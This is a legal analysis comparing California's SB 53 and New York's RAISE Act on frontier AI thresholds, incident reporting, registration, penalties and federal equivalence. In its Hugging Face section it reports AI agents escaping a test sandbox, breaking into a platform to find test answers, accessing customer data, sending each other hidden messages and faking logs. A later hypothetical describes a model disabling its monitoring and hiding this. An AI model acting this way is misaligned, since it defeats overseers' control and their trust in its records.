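If the same company had trained the same model with 9 × 10^25 operations, neither law would have required a transparency report for it, even if it were just as capable. The framework, the internal-use summaries and the incident reports also have to cover only frontier models. If a developer lost control of a model below the threshold and someone died as a result, neither law would require the developer to report it. California's law includes a sentence encouraging developers to report incidents involving such models voluntarily, but New York left it out.

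In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the threshold. This gap is therefore no longer hypothetical, and neither law requires Anthropic to publish anything about those models.

California's legislature warned in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The Claude models that advanced the frontier, however, came from a leading company. The yearly review in SB 53 is meant to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, and the definition is already too narrow by that standard.

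The threshold is also hard for outsiders to check. In the December statement, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Because New York has adopted the same threshold, regulators in either state who relied on such estimates could think a model was covered when it was not. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

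### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards turned off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

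Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He is clearly right about most of the definition. The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and none of the reported harm was physical. An autonomous cyberattack is one kind of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, but the reported damage was far below $1 billion.

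The provision on deception is harder to rule out because it requires no injury or damage. According to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

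Cal OES's better argument rests on the requirement that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither statute defines how large an increase must be to count as material, and an agency could reasonably decide that cheating on a test falls short. But Snow gave his answer on 10 August, before the outside investigators published their findings late that month. Cal OES kept its position afterward, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

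Under the compute threshold, the incident was also reportable only if at least one of the models involved had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. According to KQED, one was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. In CSIS's count from May, the only OpenAI model above the threshold was the older GPT-4.5.

The RAISE Act would probably not have changed the outcome if it had been in force, because it defines a critical safety incident the same way California does. DFS could read the deception provision more broadly than Cal OES, since neither office has to follow the other's interpretation. But New York's June text fit the attack better, because an escape from a sealed test environment looks like the kind of technical control failure that the rewrite dropped from the list of incidents.

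State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It suggested requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthening cybersecurity throughout development, according to *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Those changes would address the stage at which the agents escaped. But a developer that detected a similar escape might still not have to report it unless California also changed the definition of a critical safety incident.

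### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, relying on older and more general laws. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a civil code provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Xinhua's list of the remedies includes penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, restitution and the surrender of profits, but not SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices and a breach of another statute may count as one.

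Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. To win penalties under SB 53, however, Bonta would have to show that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or the company's framework, or that the policies it broke were part of that framework. He also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, but SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for penalties. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

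Full compliance with SB 53 would not have protected OpenAI from such a suit, because the statute, like the RAISE Act, leaves duties under other laws in place. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Under either state's definition, a developer must report a loss of control only if someone is hurt, the harm is catastrophic, or the model's deception meets the test that Cal OES found unmet in July.

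## Where the two laws still differ

Most of the differences are provisions that New York added: a faster deadline for incident reports, a register of large developers, a fee, an office that can write rules, and higher penalties for repeat violations. New York did not adopt California's whistleblower rules for AI developers. What developers must publish is nearly the same under both laws, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical.

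| Difference | California | New York | Does it change what a company must do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Yes |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Yes |
| Fee | None | A share of the office's costs | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| New duties by regulation | No general power | Office may consider more reporting | Not yet |
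| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | No, but it raises the risk |
| Whistleblowers | Special rules for AI developers | General labor law only | Yes, in California |
| Territory | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Rarely |
| Universities | No exemption | Academic research in New York exempt | Not at present |

### Seventy-two hours or fifteen days

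SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to California, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). S8828, the rewrite of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate's website, gives the developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or from when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The office's parent department, DFS, is used to this deadline because it already gives banks and insurers 72 hours to report cybersecurity incidents.

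Because the word "or" joins the two clocks, a developer might argue that it can choose the later one. But a company can't determine that an incident occurred before it has reason to believe so, so this reading would leave the reasonable-belief clock with no effect, a result courts usually avoid when interpreting statutes. The developer could also cite Hochul's approval memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, which describes the 72 hours as running from a determination and does not mention reasonable belief. However, the memorandum only summarized an agreement, and the text that lawmakers then passed contains both clocks.

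Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday, 4 January 2027, an engineer at a company covered by both laws opens logs showing that a frontier model disabled its monitoring software during ordinary internal work and concealed this, in a way that points to a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company now has grounds to believe that an incident has occurred. Its investigators confirm it on Saturday, 9 January.

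New York's deadline is Thursday, 7 January, at 09:00, two days before the investigation ends. If the company waited until 72 hours after confirming the incident, it would file on 12 January, five days late. California's deadline depends on what "discovering" means, which SB 53 does not define. The deadline is 19 January if the company discovered the incident when it read the logs, or 24 January if it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it.

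A careful company would use the earlier California date. It would also struggle to persuade California that it discovered the incident only on 9 January if it had told New York on 7 January why the event qualified as one. A report sent to both offices on 15 January would be on time in California but eight days late in New York.

New York's three-day deadline is less demanding than it looks, because the report is short and both states let a developer amend it later. The developer does need someone who can make a legal judgment within three days, including weekends. In most kinds of incident, the harm will be obvious because somebody has been hurt or killed, and the developer will be unsure only whether its model was responsible. California gives it more time to settle that question before reporting.

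Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. A developer that warns the police under that rule must still report to the New York office within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Registration, owners and the fee

New York keeps a register of large frontier developers, and California has no equivalent. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the DFS office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must give every name the company does business under, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts.

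Developers must also list their owners, a requirement that weighs much more on private companies. A privately held developer must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did at any time in the preceding five years. Beneficial owners are those who enjoy the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. A developer that is publicly traded, or whose ultimate parent is, must list only holders of 50% or more, and many such companies will have none.

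The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the reported information materially changes. A private lab that often raises money could therefore have to refile each time a new investor reaches 5% ownership.

The office must publish a list of registered developers, without their contact details. S8828 does not settle whether owners' names will also become public. Its exemption from the public records law does not mention disclosure statements, so a journalist could request the ownership lists in them. The state could still refuse if one of that law's general exceptions applied.

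Registration falls short of a license because S8828 gives the office no express power to reject a complete statement, and the statement contains nothing about whether a model is safe. If a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, the office can collect any unpaid fees and, after notice and a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day. The penalty clause mistakenly refers to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A court would probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but a company could contest a fine on this point.

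SB 53 charges developers no fee. In New York, DFS will divide the whole cost of administering the act among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The act sets no formula for the shares and no cap on the total. If the office cost $6 million a year and ten developers registered, equal shares would be $600,000 each. If shares were based on revenue, the largest companies would pay most of the cost. Either way, the fee would be a small expense for these companies. Even for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, $600,000 is 0.12% of a year's revenue.

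### The power to write rules

New York's office can adopt regulations to implement the act. It "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds they would help safety and transparency. S8828 gives three examples: information from after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and frameworks sent directly to the office.

The power to "consider" new requirements probably includes the power to impose them, though a company could argue otherwise. The phrase appears in the section on rulemaking authority, immediately after the general power to adopt rules, and there would be little reason to put it there if the office could only think about the subject. The act's purpose sets a firmer limit. Requiring developers to send in their frameworks would easily fit that purpose, but barring the release of a dangerous model would not, because it would go beyond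 reporting and publication and restore a ban that lawmakers had removed. The 10^26 threshold is in the statute, so the office cannot change it by regulation and can only recommend a change in its annual report.

Cal OES has much narrower power. SB 53 expressly lets it adopt regulations recognizing federal incident-reporting rules, but not regulations that add duties for developers. Changing SB 53's definitions requires an act of the legislature. A company that complies with both laws today must therefore watch for new regulations in New York and new bills in both states.

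### Penalties

New York allows a larger penalty for repeat violations. Its maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's is $1 million per violation. In both states, the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Each state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for the same four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with its own framework.

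If a company publishes a system card with a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and separately skips a test it promised in its framework, it risks penalties of up to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York, or $6 million altogether. If it also registers 30 days late, New York's office can add $30,000.

Late registration could cost far more than that. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* includes a missing disclosure statement among the violations that the attorney general can penalize. The law's text gives this reading some support, because the daily fine comes "in addition to any other penalty". But the attorney general's clause covers documents that a developer must publish or "transmit", while the registration clause requires it to "file" the disclosure statement. If Wiley is right, the late registration would be a third violation, carrying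 up to another $3 million in penalties, and the company's exposure in New York would rise to $7.03 million.

These totals also depend on how courts count violations. Neither law defines a single violation, so the same false sentence in four documents could be one violation or four. New York's law also doesn't make clear whether a "subsequent" violation has to come after a court has ruled on an earlier one. If so, a developer with two violations in the same lawsuit would risk only $2 million in New York, as in California.

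Neither statute stops both states from penalizing the same conduct. Each law's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, and neither law gives credit for a penalty paid elsewhere. The constitutional bar on double jeopardy would not help, because it concerns criminal punishment, and even in criminal cases the Supreme Court allows two states to prosecute the same act. A company could ask the second court to take the first penalty into account, or argue that the total is an excessive fine. The excessive-fine argument would be hard to win, since $6 million is 1.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.2% for one with $3 billion.

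Section 1427(1) of New York's law, as written in S8828, provides only for money penalties, although Gluck's comparison chart lists injunctive or declaratory relief (court orders and formal rulings on legal rights) under that subsection. Under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, the attorney general can separately ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. S8828 leaves existing remedies in place, so a company that repeatedly broke the RAISE Act could still face a court order, though one late report probably would not be enough.

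New York's law also has a clause, absent from SB 53, that preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for a harm. The clause will rarely matter in a penalty case, because the penalties are for failing to disclose, report or follow a framework. A developer that hid an incident would have broken the law even if someone else had caused the incident.

### Whistleblowers

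SB 53 gives special protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against them if they do. The protections cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, provided the employee has reasonable cause to believe what is reported. Gluck's chart lists contractors as protected too, but the definition in SB 53 includes only employees.

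SB 53's whistleblower protections cover more models than the rest of the law because they define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no compute threshold. A covered employee at a frontier developer would be protected when reporting a danger from a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is too few to require the company to publish a transparency report on it.

Every frontier developer must tell these employees about their rights. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, update the person who reported every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for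 legitimate reasons. A court can award the employee's legal fees and order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal.

S8828 has no whistleblower provisions, but New York's general labor law already prohibits much of the retaliation that SB 53 prohibits. Section 740 of the Labor Law protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A worker who reports a violation of the RAISE Act will be protected once the act takes effect. Section 740 covers employees in any job and, since 2022, former employees and individual contractors. California's general whistleblower law also covers employees outside the specialist group that SB 53 protects.

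Bores's office therefore had good reason to believe that existing law covered most of the deleted section. But New York does not require an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates or notice to directors. Section 740 also does not hold employers to a clear-and-convincing standard, and it requires workers to make a good-faith effort to alert their employer before they go to a public body, except in some cases, such as imminent danger.

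A company covered by both laws must build the internal reporting channel for California and could easily open it to all its employees, but it may not have to. Although SB 53 sets no geographic limit on which employees it protects, California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not cover work done entirely outside the state. A safety researcher in Manhattan may therefore be protected only by New York's section 740.

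In September 2026, the New York attorney general's office urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through its whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The portal doesn't impose any requirements on companies.

### Territory, universities and smaller exclusions

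New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, while SB 53 has no such clause. The difference has no effect on a company that sells access to its models nationwide, because its customers will include New Yorkers.

The RAISE Act's geographic limit could matter for a model that a company uses only internally. If engineers in San Francisco trained and used the model, and nobody in New York had access, the company would not have to send New York internal-use summaries for it. If engineers at a new New York office began using it, the model would be operating partly in the state and the law would apply. One remote employee using it in Brooklyn might be enough. The clause limits which models the law covers, but not where an incident must happen, so a developer would have to report an incident in Tokyo if the model also operated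 in New York.

SB 53 has no express clause limiting its geographic reach, but California courts would use the same presumption against applying state law to conduct elsewhere, and the federal Constitution limits how far any state can regulate business beyond its borders. A developer with no operations or customers in California would have a strong case that SB 53 does not cover it, though it would have to rely on those general limits.

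New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to New York's research institutions. Universities do not currently train models anywhere near 10^26 operations, so the exemption changes little today. If a rich university ever did, it could count as a large frontier developer in California, because the $500 million test is not limited to commercial companies. New York would then exempt Columbia for its academic research, but neither state would exempt Stanford.

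Two provisions appear only in SB 53. The first exempts a developer where the law strictly conflicts with the terms of its contract with a federal agency. If a defense contract prohibited a company from disclosing how it had tested a model, the contract would prevail over California's statute, while in New York the company would have to rely on the redaction clause or on federal law. The second overrides city and county rules adopted after the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. S8828 has no such provision, so New York City could try to add its own requirements, although a court might find that the state law implicitly preempts them.

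SB 53 also provides for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, if the state funds the work. This provision imposes no duties on developers.

### Who may read the confidential filings

New York's office can share more of what it receives. California's sharing clause covers incident reports and whistleblower reports, but does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use. New York's clause covers those summaries and incident reports, and requires the office to consider sending them to the attorney general.

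New York's safeguards are also looser. Cal OES must restrict reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know", whereas New York's office must restrict them to staff who are "authorized to know". Before passing on an incident report, California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, while New York's office may consider them.

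None of this requires developers to make another filing. But a developer that expects more officials to read its summaries may write them more cautiously, and it will probably send the same text to both states, so California could learn less as well. On the other hand, other states could learn sooner about a risk that one state spots. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share such reports securely through a platform financial regulators already use. In that case, putting the office inside a financial regulator might prove useful.

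### How New York is putting the law into effect

The rewrite created the DFS office without naming it. In her 2026 State of the State program, Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). After signing the act, she also brought in the state's information technology office and its homeland security division to help prepare, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

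DIGIT got its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Hochul appointed Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. She also said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", which the act does not require (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DFS staff with experience in technology regulation and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and WRFA reported that more full-time staff would join within weeks or months.

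DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The duties to publish frameworks and report incidents begin in January. WRFA conflated the two dates when it said developers would have to register and follow strict guidelines "come November".

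DIGIT and the attorney general will share enforcement, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. DIGIT can fine companies over registration and unpaid fees, while the attorney general must go to court to seek the larger penalties. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead that work. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will run it. The unit is part of that division and will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to James (2026), in *Here's What My Office Did This Week*.

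StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and AI-altered intimate images. Those laws are likely to produce a steady flow of public complaints. Violations of the RAISE Act will be harder to find, because much of the evidence will be inside a few companies or in confidential filings. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring when James announced it.

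Press accounts of the rollout, from WRFA in September to EconoTimes in November, mention no proposed regulations. New York normally requires a public comment period before a regulation becomes final, so an ordinary rule proposed in December could not be ready by 1 January. Unless DFS issues an emergency rule, developers will begin with the text of the act and any instructions on the portal, without a published rule on how DFS will divide its costs.

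## When following another rule counts as compliance

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let a developer report critical safety incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's own, if the state has designated that rule as equivalent. Neither state appears to have designated one yet.

An equivalence clause lets a state decide whether to accept compliance with another rule in place of its own. If a federal agency required developers to report incidents within 48 hours, for example, New York could accept compliance with that rule and still penalize a developer that missed the federal deadline. If Congress instead preempted New York's rule, the state would have no choice and no reporting duty left to enforce.

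Under mutual recognition, the two states would instead accept reports made under each other's laws. A safe harbor shields a company from liability if it does something the law specifies, which could be following an equivalent rule or something much easier, such as signing a voluntary code. In 2025, OpenAI asked California for the easier kind.

### How New York's clause works

Section 1422 of the RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, sets out the procedure:

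1. The DFS office adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident-reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require reports to New York.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to the office.
3. The developer then counts as complying with New York's reporting deadlines to the extent that it meets the federal rule.
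4. If it breaks the federal rule, it violates the RAISE Act.
5. Whenever it sends federal authorities an incident report that the rule requires, it sends the office a copy at the same time.
6. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

The office can choose whether to designate a qualifying rule, and a developer cannot decide for itself that a federal rule is sufficient. The office must revoke a designation if the rule stops qualifying, but it could act late. If a federal agency lengthened a designated deadline from 72 hours to 30 days, developers could argue that the longer deadline applied until the office acted. The office could prevent this by designating only the version of the rule in force on a particular date.

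Declaring that it will follow a federal rule could also leave a developer worse off. Suppose it chose a designated federal rule with a 48-hour deadline and filed its report after 60 hours. The report would have been on time under New York's ordinary rule, but because the developer chose the federal rule, filing late violates state law. The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to report an incident "as required by" section 1422, which contains the equivalence clause, so the late report could probably draw the act's usual penalties.

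In return, the developer would save very little work, because it must send New York a copy anyway. A cautious lawyer might advise it to skip the declaration and send DFS its federal report within 72 hours, with the four items New York requires. The clause would be more useful if the federal rule defined incidents differently, or set a slightly longer deadline that the office still considered equivalent.

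### California's version

The clause in SB 53, as enacted, has the same conditions, declaration and duty to revoke, and Cal OES makes the designation. But California does not require developers to send it copies of their federal incident reports. A developer using a designated federal rule could report only to a federal agency, and Cal OES would learn of the incident only if that agency or someone else passed it on. Cal OES's yearly public report covers incidents it has reviewed, so it could leave out those reported only to federal authorities.

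California's clause therefore saves developers a filing but leaves the state with somewhat less information. Under New York's clause, the state still gets the information, and developers avoid only a separate deadline and format.

New York also changed the clause's scope. California compares a federal rule with the requirements of "this section", meaning its section on incident reports, while New York compares it with one subdivision. New York needed the change because it had moved the confidential summaries of internal-use risk into its reporting section. Under California's wording, a developer following a federal rule on incidents could have argued that it no longer owed New York those summaries. The drafters caught this problem but missed the similar one in the public records exemption.

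In both states, the comparison includes the duty to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger. A federal rule that sets a short reporting deadline but doesn't require an emergency warning might therefore not qualify.

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) called the clause a "compliance pathway" and presented it as a way to spare businesses duplicate requirements if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective. Newsom asked the legislature to keep SB 53's "high bar" in any further adjustments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), suggested that the clause might lay the groundwork for a national incident-reporting standard. It also said the comparison was with the whole bill, which is broader than the text allows.

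The clauses matter only if Congress leaves state reporting rules in place. SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect on the RAISE Act.

### What the clauses leave out

Even if both states designated the same federal rule, a large developer would still have to meet every other requirement in the two laws, including the published framework and New York's registration and fee. The equivalence clauses do not allow a federal rule to replace these requirements, however similar it is.

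Neither state can designate the other's law, because the clauses cover only federal documents. New York could not solve this through its general power to write regulations. A regulation accepting reports filed on California's 15-day schedule would contradict the act's 72-hour deadline, so the legislature would have to amend the act.

For now, the lack of mutual recognition is a small burden on developers. They can already send the same report to both offices if it meets New York's deadline, so recognition would spare them only the second submission. New York could lose more than developers would gain. If it accepted California's reports as they stand, companies could take 15 days to report, and New York would lose the shorter deadline its legislators fought to keep. Recognition between states with different rules tends to favor the looser rule unless each state sets a minimum.

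In May 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page on reporting under SB 53, directed developers to the state's own portal and mentioned no federal alternative. New York's clause is not yet in force. No federal rule is an obvious candidate for designation, either. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, well within California's deadline. But that rule is meant to inform investors, so it probably would not meet the requirement that a designated rule be aimed at catastrophic risk.

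### A ten-day federal deadline

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 10 days, defined those incidents as the two states do, and left state law in place. California could designate the rule because its own deadline is 15 days, but New York probably could not, because its deadline is 72 hours. The two states' clauses are nearly identical, but under each, the federal rule is compared with that state's own deadline.

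If a company discovered and confirmed an incident at 09:00 on Monday, 1 March 2027, its report to New York would be due at 09:00 on Thursday, 4 March, and its federal report on 11 March. The federal report would also satisfy California if California had designated the federal rule and the company had declared its intent to use it. Otherwise, a report to California would be due on 16 March. Either way, the company would have to write its report by 4 March and could then send the same document to each government, so California's designation would save it one submission.

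The table shows how other federal deadlines might fare if the federal rule otherwise matched the two states' rules.

| Federal deadline | Could California designate it? | Could New York designate it? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Yes | Yes |
| 72 hours, but only from confirmation of the incident | Probably | Doubtful |
| 4 days | Yes | Arguable |
| 10 days | Yes | Probably not |
| 30 days | Probably not | No |

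Some answers are uncertain because neither law defines "substantially equivalent". A 4-day deadline is only 24 hours longer than New York's, and the office could reasonably decide that the difference has little effect on safety. A 72-hour deadline that started only once a company had confirmed an incident could allow much more time than New York's, because New York's clock also starts when the company has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

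New York could arguably designate even the 10-day rule, because the comparison is between reporting requirements as a whole. The office might accept a longer deadline if the federal rule covered more events, such as a theft of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone. New York might then learn of incidents that it would never hear about under its own law. But a faster deadline is the main thing the relevant subdivision adds to California's text, and a court might not accept that broader coverage makes up for a week's delay.

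To replace both states' reporting deadlines, a federal rule would therefore need a deadline about as short as New York's. The same would apply to the reporting rules in bills now pending in Congress.

### Guidance that binds nobody

Both clauses cover federal guidance documents as well as laws and regulations. Guidance is an agency's published advice, and companies can usually ignore it without penalty. For example, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, could advise developers to report incidents within 48 hours of suspecting them. Both states could designate that advice, even though no federal official could punish a company for ignoring it.

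Once a developer declared that it would follow the voluntary federal guidance, however, breaking it would violate state law. The states would in effect make the guidance binding on the companies that chose it, while other companies would remain under the ordinary state deadlines. Federal experts could then design a common reporting system without waiting for Congress.

Relying on guidance is a weakness because an agency can usually rewrite or withdraw it more easily than a regulation. If CAISI dropped its 48-hour deadline after a change of administration, both states would have to revoke their designations, and developers would again face two separate state deadlines. California would also be relying on CAISI, a federal body, to forward reports that CAISI might have no legal duty to share.

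### Standards inside the framework

The laws give outside standards a weaker role in the frontier AI framework. A large developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but adopting one does not count as complying with either law. A company that fully followed an international risk-management standard would still have to cover the framework's other nine topics.

This looser approach still lets a company reuse its work. OpenAI, which has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, describes its safety protocols in a governance framework that follows California's definitions, CIO Dive reports. A developer can describe the same tests and safeguards to European and American regulators as long as the American version covers everything the states require.

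A voluntary standard can also become enforceable when a company commits to it in its framework. If the company promises to test its models on the schedule in an international standard and then skips a test, it risks state penalties.

SB 53 also includes a process for bringing its definitions closer to federal ones. In its yearly review, California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. It must consider the thresholds in international standards but need not adopt them. If Congress defined frontier models by their abilities instead of by training compute, the department would normally have to recommend the same change, and the legislature would decide whether to make it. New York's office can also recommend updates, but the RAISE Act does not require it to follow federal definitions.

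### OpenAI's proposal of August 2025

OpenAI asked for much broader recognition while California's legislature was still considering SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), urged the state to treat developers as complying with its requirements if they signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code or entered into "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. The EU code helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with CAISI, so it expected to qualify both ways.

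Lehane argued that the EU code already had requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that duplicating them would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored state law. He also argued that national bodies could run tests that a state could not, because some require sensitive information and national security expertise, and that recognizing agreements with those bodies would encourage developers to work with them. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures could create a patchwork that slowed innovation without improving safety.

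The point about expertise is fair for testing models, since nobody would expect Cal OES, an emergency management agency, to run classified tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon. But SB 53 does not require the state to test models, and a state can enforce disclosure and reporting duties without classified information. A blogger writing as nomadsvagabonds made much the same reply in *The Safe Harbor Trap*.

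A bigger problem was that the proposal depended on which agreements a company had signed, not on its conduct, as SB 53's equivalence clause does. A developer could have signed the EU code, broken it, and still claimed to comply with California law. European officials would have been responsible for enforcement, and they might have had little reason to act over a model the company sold in California but not in Europe. An agreement with CAISI would have been weaker still, since it is voluntary, focuses on national security and need not lead to any published results.

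The proposal would also have removed duties that the substitutes did not impose. The EU code requires companies to publish safety information only as far as necessary for certain purposes, while SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish its framework, subject to redactions. An agreement to let a federal agency test models would not replace a channel for employees to report dangers.

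The *Safe Harbor Trap* essay misquotes Lehane's letter in places, but it usefully distinguishes harmonization from substitution. Harmonization aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork while each government keeps its own power to enforce. Substitution lets compliance with one set of rules count as compliance with another. nomadsvagabonds argues that substitution nullifies the second government's authority, but that is not always true. SB 53's own clause is a form of substitution, yet California keeps its authority because breaking the federal rule violates state law.

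California could have extended that design to other duties by accepting a framework written for the EU code, if the company published it, followed it and remained liable to state penalties. But this would have saved developers little work, because SB 53 prescribes which topics a framework must cover but not which tests developers must run, so they can already reuse most of what they write for Europe. OpenAI's broader version would have saved them more, mainly by freeing them from duties that the EU code and the CAISI agreements did not contain.

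OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, but when Newsom signed it, the company welcomed "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", as Fortune (2025) reported. If California had adopted the 2025 proposal, a developer that signed an agreement with a federal agency could have avoided even the monitoring and cybersecurity duties that OpenAI asked the state to add in August 2026.

OpenAI had also argued in 2025 that large firms could afford compliance costs that startups often could not. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, making a similar point against OpenAI's 2026 request. Kimura thought the additional requirements could protect established companies from competitors but might also be necessary for safety.

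### Swaps and stablecoins

Financial regulators call this approach substituted compliance and use it for swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange streams of payments. A foreign bank that deals in swaps with American customers may be subject to both its home country's rules and those of the U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Since 2013, the commission has let such dealers meet some of its requirements by following home-country rules that it has found comparable.

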